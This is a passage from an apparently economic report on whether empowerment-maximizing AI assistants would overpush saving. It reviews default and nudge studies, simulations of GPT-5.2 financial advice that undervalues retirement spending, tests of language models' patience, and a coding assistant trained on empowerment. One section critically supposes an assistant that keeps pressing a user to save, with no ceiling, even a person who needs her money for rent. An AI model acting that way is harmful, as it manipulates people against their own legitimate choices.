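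Later evidence is mixed. Alberto Bisin and Kyle Hyndman reported in 2020 that students were keen to set themselves deadlines, but the deadlines did not make them more likely to finish their tasks. In a 2018 paper, Richard Patterson tested software that let students in an online course limit their time on distracting websites. Students offered the software spent 24% more time on coursework and were 40% more likely to complete the course. Other students received reminders to get back to work, which had no clear effect.

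Deadlines can also make people decide without telling them what to choose. Beshears and colleagues describe an employer that at first required every new employee to choose a contribution rate, which could be zero, by a set date. The employer later let people sign up whenever they liked. Participation after three months was 28 percentage points higher with the deadline than under the later system, which took two and a half years to reach the same level. Where people were already free to join, a simplified form with a suggested rate raised participation by 10 to 20 percentage points.

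Both methods deal with the procrastination that kept Ruth from filling in her pension form, and neither needs an assistant with the goal of increasing her wealth. An unbiased employee who wants to contribute nothing loses only a few minutes.

### Messages to students

Philip Oreopoulos and Uros Petronijevic spent five years testing online exercises and text messages on nearly 25,000 university students at three campuses. The exercises asked students to set goals and plan their time, and some students also received coaching by text message throughout the year. In *The Remarkable Unresponsiveness of College Students to Nudging* (2019), they reported that none of the programmes significantly improved grades or kept more students enrolled, even among students who were likely to drop out.

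Surveyed students studied five to eight hours a week less than they had planned, and the programmes did not close that gap. Coaching made some students realise that good grades would take more work, but they lowered the grades they expected instead of working harder.

These students accepted the messages but adjusted something else, as savers often do with a default. Not every such adjustment is clearly a mistake, because a student who settles for a B may need time for friends, a job or a sick parent. But the long-run criterion counts the gap between planned and actual study hours as a loss, so the messages also failed the students whom present bias was hurting.

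In an earlier trial by the same economists, students assigned to an older student who met with them regularly improved their average grades by about 0.3 standard deviations, while an online exercise and text messages had no measurable effect. Such coaching is expensive. Georgia State University had success with a cheaper method, a chatbot that texted students in a single government course about their assignments and exams. It raised the share earning a B or better by about eight percentage points.

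Messages about other decisions have often failed at scale. Kelli Bird, Benjamin Castleman and colleagues reported in 2021 that campaigns encouraging more than 800,000 American students to apply for financial aid had no effect on whether they went to college. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos found much smaller effects in trials run by government nudge units than in trials published in academic journals. They attributed 60% to 70% of the difference to journals' preference for striking results. Their comparison excluded defaults, which change what happens when people do nothing.

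### What push-back does to the balance

The earlier calculations of how hard an assistant should push assumed that nobody would undo the push. In the nine companies, people and circumstances undid roughly three-quarters of the push. The table applies that share to the three-period example, in which Ruth has a β of 0.7 and the assistant's push of 0.20 stops before the last period. Losses are percentages of lifetime spending.

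| | No push | Push of 0.20 | Same push with three-quarters undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth (β = 0.7) | 2.5% | 0.1% | 1.3% |
| No bias (β = 1) | 0 | 2.4% | 0.15% |

When people undo part of the push, Ruth loses about half of the benefit, but the unbiased person avoids nearly all of the harm. This favours mild pushes that people can undo. The calculation assumes that everyone undoes the same share. That overstates how well Ruth does if present bias is what makes people cash out their pensions. It also overstates how well low-paid workers do when they never get round to opting out.

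### An assistant that does not go away

A default takes effect when someone joins a company and mostly stops influencing her when she leaves, but an assistant could go with her. Choi and colleagues suggest carrying a person's contribution rate over to her next job and making old balances harder to withdraw. An assistant could do much of this by itself by enrolling Ruth at her new employer, moving her old pension across and reminding her why she had wanted to leave it alone. If it persuaded everyone at the four companies to keep their money in the system, the gain from automatic enrolment would rise from 0.6% back to about 1.5% of income. Proponents could fairly say that the results from defaults understate what a persistent assistant would achieve.

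The assistant would be just as persistent with people who had good reasons for undoing the default. A woman who needs her 3,000 dollars for rent between jobs would hear the same arguments as a woman who wants a new television. A default also has a fixed rate, and the escalation plans in the study stopped at 6% to 15% of pay. An empowerment-maximizing assistant has no such ceiling and could raise the subject again whenever someone spent money.

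It is unclear how well repeated advice would work. Students ignored a year of text messages, which suggests that repeated messages achieve little without a personal relationship. Yet employees seem to have treated even a default with no stated recommendation as advice, and coaching by a person changed students' grades. An assistant that knew Ruth's circumstances and answered her objections would be more like the coach than the text messages.

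The assistant would probably have the most influence by handling paperwork, since much of a default's effect comes from the trouble of changing it. It could remove that trouble whether Ruth wanted to join a plan or leave one. But an assistant that maximized her options would have a reason to make joining easy and no similar reason to help her leave.

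## What current AI systems advise about saving and spending

*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain report using AI for financial guidance. Companies trained these chatbots on human writing and human ratings, not to maximize anyone's empowerment, and people who write about money mostly tell their readers to save. The chatbots' advice therefore shows what an assistant that leans toward prudence does, but not what an assistant that gave enjoyment no value would do.

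### Simulating a lifetime of advice

Choukhmane and colleagues studied how people would fare if they followed a chatbot's advice every year of their adult lives. They recruited 1,000 American adults, roughly representative in age, sex and income, and asked each to write three messages to an AI adviser. People described their finances in the first, asked how much to spend over the coming year in the second, and asked how to invest in the third. The messages averaged 43, 27 and 27 words, respectively. The researchers kept 952 sets after dropping those that seemed AI-generated or strayed from the topic.

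They then simulated 1,000 people from the age of 22 until they died or reached the end of their 89th year. Each started with nothing, and their pay, job losses and investment returns varied as they do in US data. Each year, the researchers' program drew the messages of a respondent with a similar age, income and job status, replaced the figures with the simulated person's own, and sent the result to GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. A smaller model turned the reply into dollar amounts for spending and saving, which set the person's finances for the next year. GPT-5.2 had no memory of its earlier advice.

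In the example printed in full, a 25-year-old who wanted to go out more without giving up savings wrote, "I have a good grip on money and actually struggle to justify spending." The program gave these words to a simulated 26-year-old with $62,223 in take-home pay and $24,380 saved. GPT-5.2 recommended an emergency fund, automatic investing of 15% to 25% of pay, and a separate account called "FUN". The 26-year-old was to move $300 to $600 into this account each month and either spend it or put it toward a bigger experience. An assistant that counted only options would have no reason to suggest the FUN account.

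The smaller model recorded this advice as $17,845 of saving, or 29% of take-home pay. That sum includes $5,400 in cash and bonds, which is exactly twelve months of the suggested fun money at its midpoint of $450. The smaller model seems to have counted the fun money as savings. The same mistake may have inflated the saving figures for other people, but it probably doesn't explain the main results, because they were similar when GPT-5.2 gave the dollar amounts itself.

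### Saving quickly and spending slowly

The advice would do a great deal for people with no reserves. In every age group, more than 20% of the respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, virtually everyone had more than that by the age of 30. Employed people saved 21% of take-home pay in their twenties, 18% in their forties and 7% in their early sixties, and people typically retired with more than $1 million. They also held shares, mostly through diversified funds, whereas a third of the respondents held none. The life-cycle model, the usual benchmark for undersaving, favours all of this in broad terms. (The totals depend on generous returns. The simulation has shares earning about 8.4% a year after inflation, the American average from 1925 to 2006.)

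GPT-5.2 recommended a saving rate about 10 percentage points lower when a message mentioned financial difficulty than it did for otherwise similar people. When a message mentioned inflation or the risk of a recession, the recommended rate was about 4 points higher.

The advice goes wrong in retirement, when people ought to spend what they have saved. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were at or below 4% of a person's assets, a rule of thumb that many financial advisers use. In the life-cycle model, almost nobody withdrew so little. Suppose Ruth retires at 65 with $1 million and keeps 60% of it in shares, about the proportion that people in their early sixties held under GPT-5.2's advice. At the simulation's average returns, she would earn about 4.6% a year after inflation and tax. If she withdrew 4% of her savings each year, she would still have about $1.1 million at 90.

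That caution would protect her if markets did badly. Some people also want to leave money to their children, though respondents rarely mentioned it. Many retired American couples already withdraw only about 2% of their savings a year, so even this advice could lead them to spend more.

The same reluctance appeared when people lost their jobs and their income fell by about half. GPT-5.2 had them cut their spending by about the same proportion, even when they had savings. In the life-cycle model, spending barely fell because people used their reserves. GPT-5.2 had unemployed people in their twenties spend an average of $13,363 a year out of $16,449 in benefits, although they held about $29,000 on average. It had those in their early sixties live on about $27,000 a year, with average wealth of $1.9 million. Wealth varied widely around these averages, but reserves are meant to cover spending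 during unemployment.

### What a better question changed

Some of this caution came from what people wrote. Choukhmane and colleagues also tried a structured message, which they call the academic prompt. It listed the client's age, pay and savings, stated what returns to expect, and asked for life-cycle planning in the client's best interest. It also said the client was single and did not care about leaving an inheritance. The table compares the two kinds of message. The structured message's figures for round numbers and withdrawals come from their March 2026 draft.

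| GPT-5.2's advice | Messages written by the public | Structured message |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawals at or below 4% of assets | 98% | 9% |
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 15% |
| Spending after a job loss | Falls by about half | Falls less and recovers sooner |

The structured message differed in several ways, so the comparison can't show which mattered most. The line about wealth after death probably mattered for withdrawals, since a retiree who wants to leave nothing has less reason to protect her balance. Unlike an empowerment-maximizing assistant, a chatbot can act on a statement like that.

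### How patient the advice is

Choukhmane and colleagues searched for the preferences that would lead a person in their life-cycle model to save as much as GPT-5.2 recommended. They found a yearly discount factor of 1.034. (They call it β, but it is the steady factor that this report calls δ.) With this factor, satisfaction next year counts for slightly more than the same satisfaction now, and satisfaction in thirty years counts for about 2.7 times as much. Economists usually assume a factor slightly below 1.

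The researchers got similar results when they repeated the simulation with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra. The table applies each estimate to Ruth's savings, which will be 130 units in a year and are worth 123.5 units today by her own long-run standard.

| Source of the advice | Implied δ | Value of the savings on the day | Excess over 123.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, public's messages | 1.034 | 134.4 | 10.9 |
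| GPT-5.6 Terra, public's messages | 1.032 | 134.2 | 10.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, public's messages | 1.054 | 137.0 | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.2, structured message | 0.990 | 128.7 | 5.2 |

With the holiday worth 100, the advice in every row, to save, is correct. But if the holiday were worth 130, Ruth's long-run preference would be to go, and the advice behind the first three rows would still be to save.

Advising too much saving might help if people follow advice only in part. Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a chatbot may set a high target because people tend to fall short of it. On the day, Ruth's present bias leads her to value the savings at 86.5. If GPT-5.2's advice moved her about three-quarters of the way from there to 134.4, she would end up at 123.5, the correct value. A person with no bias starts at 123.5, so any movement toward the advice makes her a little too thrifty.

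The March draft compared the advice to a commitment device. That goes too far, since a chatbot's advice doesn't restrict anything and the user can close the window. There is also no evidence that anyone designed the models to compensate for people's lapses. The models may be repeating rules from personal finance books, whose writers also had reason to ask for more than they expected readers to do, to allow for lapses.

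The researchers fitted the factor of 1.034 to wealth during working life and to the share of money in stocks, but not to withdrawals in retirement. It therefore understates the problem at the end of life, when the model with this factor would still withdraw money faster than GPT-5.2 recommended.

### Who receives which advice

Choukhmane and colleagues ran the simulation again with messages from one group of respondents at a time, keeping pay, job losses and market returns the same. Messages from respondents who missed at least one of five questions on a standard financial-literacy quiz led to $46,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than the others' messages did. This was because GPT-5.2 advised them to put less of their savings in shares, by 1.6 percentage points on average, though it also advised them to save slightly more.

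For people who had not used AI for financial advice in the previous three months, the gap was $100,000, or 5.7%, and almost all of it came from lower recommended saving. GPT-5.2 received only their messages, which were somewhat shorter and included dollar figures less often.

Messages written by women led to 4.1% less wealth than those written by men, mainly because GPT-5.2 recommended fewer shares. To find out why, the researchers randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" to messages that did not reveal the writer's sex. About two-thirds of the difference in a year's recommended holding of diversified shares came from what men and women had written, and a third from the added label. Recommended saving rates did not clearly differ between men and women.

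Ending up with less wealth is not always worse here, because the AI systems advise people to save more than is optimal in the life-cycle model at ordinary discount factors. People new to AI may therefore have received saving advice slightly closer to the benchmark. The advice also varies by chance, and when the researchers sent the same person's message five times, the recommended yearly spending typically varied by about $3,200 (the median standard deviation).

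The gaps matter most for people with small reserves, who gain most from saving early. In Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, an article for MIT's business school, Choukhmane says, "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is." He thinks the real challenge is to make the advice work for them anyway.

### Whether people act on it

All these results describe people who do exactly what the chatbot recommends. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open how many people would do so. They cite early evidence from a 2026 paper by Austin Moss, Jackie Wegner and Sarah Zechman on customers of an AI-powered investment adviser. The customers acted on its recommendations, but those who intervened more got worse returns for the risk they took. This evidence is about investment choices and does not show that the customers saved more.

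According to the Star-Telegram, a Texas newspaper, a paper in *Financial Planning Review* compared workers by where they got financial advice. Compared with those who took none, users of AI tools were 75% more likely to be putting money aside for retirement, and clients of a human planner were 181% more likely. But people who already intend to save are more likely to seek advice, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference the advice caused. The paper also grouped chatbots with automated investment services, which can move money by themselves.

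A convincing test would randomly assign some people to use a chatbot and track all participants' bank accounts, pensions and debts for several years. Debts matter because part of the extra saving from Britain's automatic pension enrolment came with extra borrowing.

### Asking the models to choose for themselves

Another line of research asks the models how patient they are. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller sum now and a larger sum later. Researchers score it with a single number, k, where a sum due in D days is worth

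value now = sum / (1 + k × D)

People's average daily discount rate was about 0.013, and the language models' rates were three to eight times lower. At these rates, 100 dollars due in thirty days is worth about 72 dollars now for a typical person and 89 to 95 dollars for a model.

The scores changed when the models reasoned step by step before answering. A small model became more present-biased, while a larger version became more patient.

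They also tested 30 models on whether their choices made sense. A typical question offered 20,000 dollars in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, with a deadline of a few years that only the smaller sum could meet. Qwen3-4B, the small model they studied most closely, chose the larger sum about half the time, depending on which option came first. Only some of the most capable commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose sensibly at least 95% of the time.

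The researchers also shifted the small model's preference by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity. This multiplied the odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, though adding the pattern more strongly degraded the model's writing. If the method works in larger models, a developer could in principle directly set how much an AI adviser favors the long term, but would still have to decide how much is right for each user.

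*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) examines more carefully whether such answers are meaningful. It scores how a model trades off patience against impatience, and also checks whether the model's choices are consistent with one another and whether it can do the same task when given only one clear goal. Most recent models did well on both checks, and rewording the patience test in 36 ways hardly changed the tradeoff score. So a capable model can have a steady tendency on this kind of test, though rewording a question is a milder challenge than changing the situation.

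Even if a model's score is consistent when it chooses between two sums of money for itself, that is little evidence of how it would advise people. The model has no rent to pay and no friends to visit. Even for people, choices about money are weak evidence of how strongly they prefer enjoyment now, and a model can't enjoy spending the money.

If the models' k is extended to a full year, 100 dollars received at the end of it is worth 39 to 63 dollars now, which is patient only compared with people. Yet GPT-5.2's advice to savers implied that next year counts for more than this one. These results are not directly comparable, because they come from different models and the questionnaire concerns sums of money while the discount factor concerns satisfaction. But GPT-5.2's implied factor also fell from 1.034 to 0.990 when only the message changed. Finding out how hard a chatbot pushes Ruth to save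 therefore requires examining what it tells people like her.

### A coding assistant trained on empowerment

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to empower people, though only to help them write computer programs. Programmers commonly complain that a coding assistant suggests a large block of code, which they accept and then have to repair where it guessed wrong. Ellis, Myers and colleagues wanted an assistant that would write the obvious parts and stop when there was a decision to make.

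They reasoned that a person typing predictable code has little empowerment at that moment, because her keystrokes carry almost no information about how the program will turn out. Their method, Empower, cuts existing human-written programs at random points and uses a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut is. It then selects the longest stretch that stays above a set probability and trains the assistant to produce it.

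Suppose the limit is a probability of 0.5 and the next four words have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. The first three together have a probability of 0.68, and adding the fourth lowers it to 0.21, so the assistant learns to write three words and leave the fourth to the programmer.

Eighteen people tried both the assistant trained with Empower and a strong conventional one, and 14 of them (78%) preferred the Empower assistant. If people had no preference, a majority that large would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. The Empower assistant made 38% fewer suggestions, but people accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% fewer of the characters they had accepted. In a larger test with simulated programmers, training with Empower nearly tripled the success rate on difficult problems, compared with conventional training to continue human code.

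The result is encouraging for coding, but it isn't yet evidence about money. Accepting a line of code uses nothing up, and the programmer can delete it a minute later, but Ruth can't get back the money she spends on a holiday or a year she went without one. The sessions were also too short for present enjoyment to conflict with later options.

Training also never required the assistant to calculate how many options a person would have in future. It learned to continue what people had written, stopping at the next uncertain point. A similar assistant for household money might fill in the routine parts of Ruth's pension form and leave the contribution rate to her. But if it learned from her bank records, it would also learn her habits, so if she ordered a takeaway every Friday instead of saving the money, it would place the order for her.
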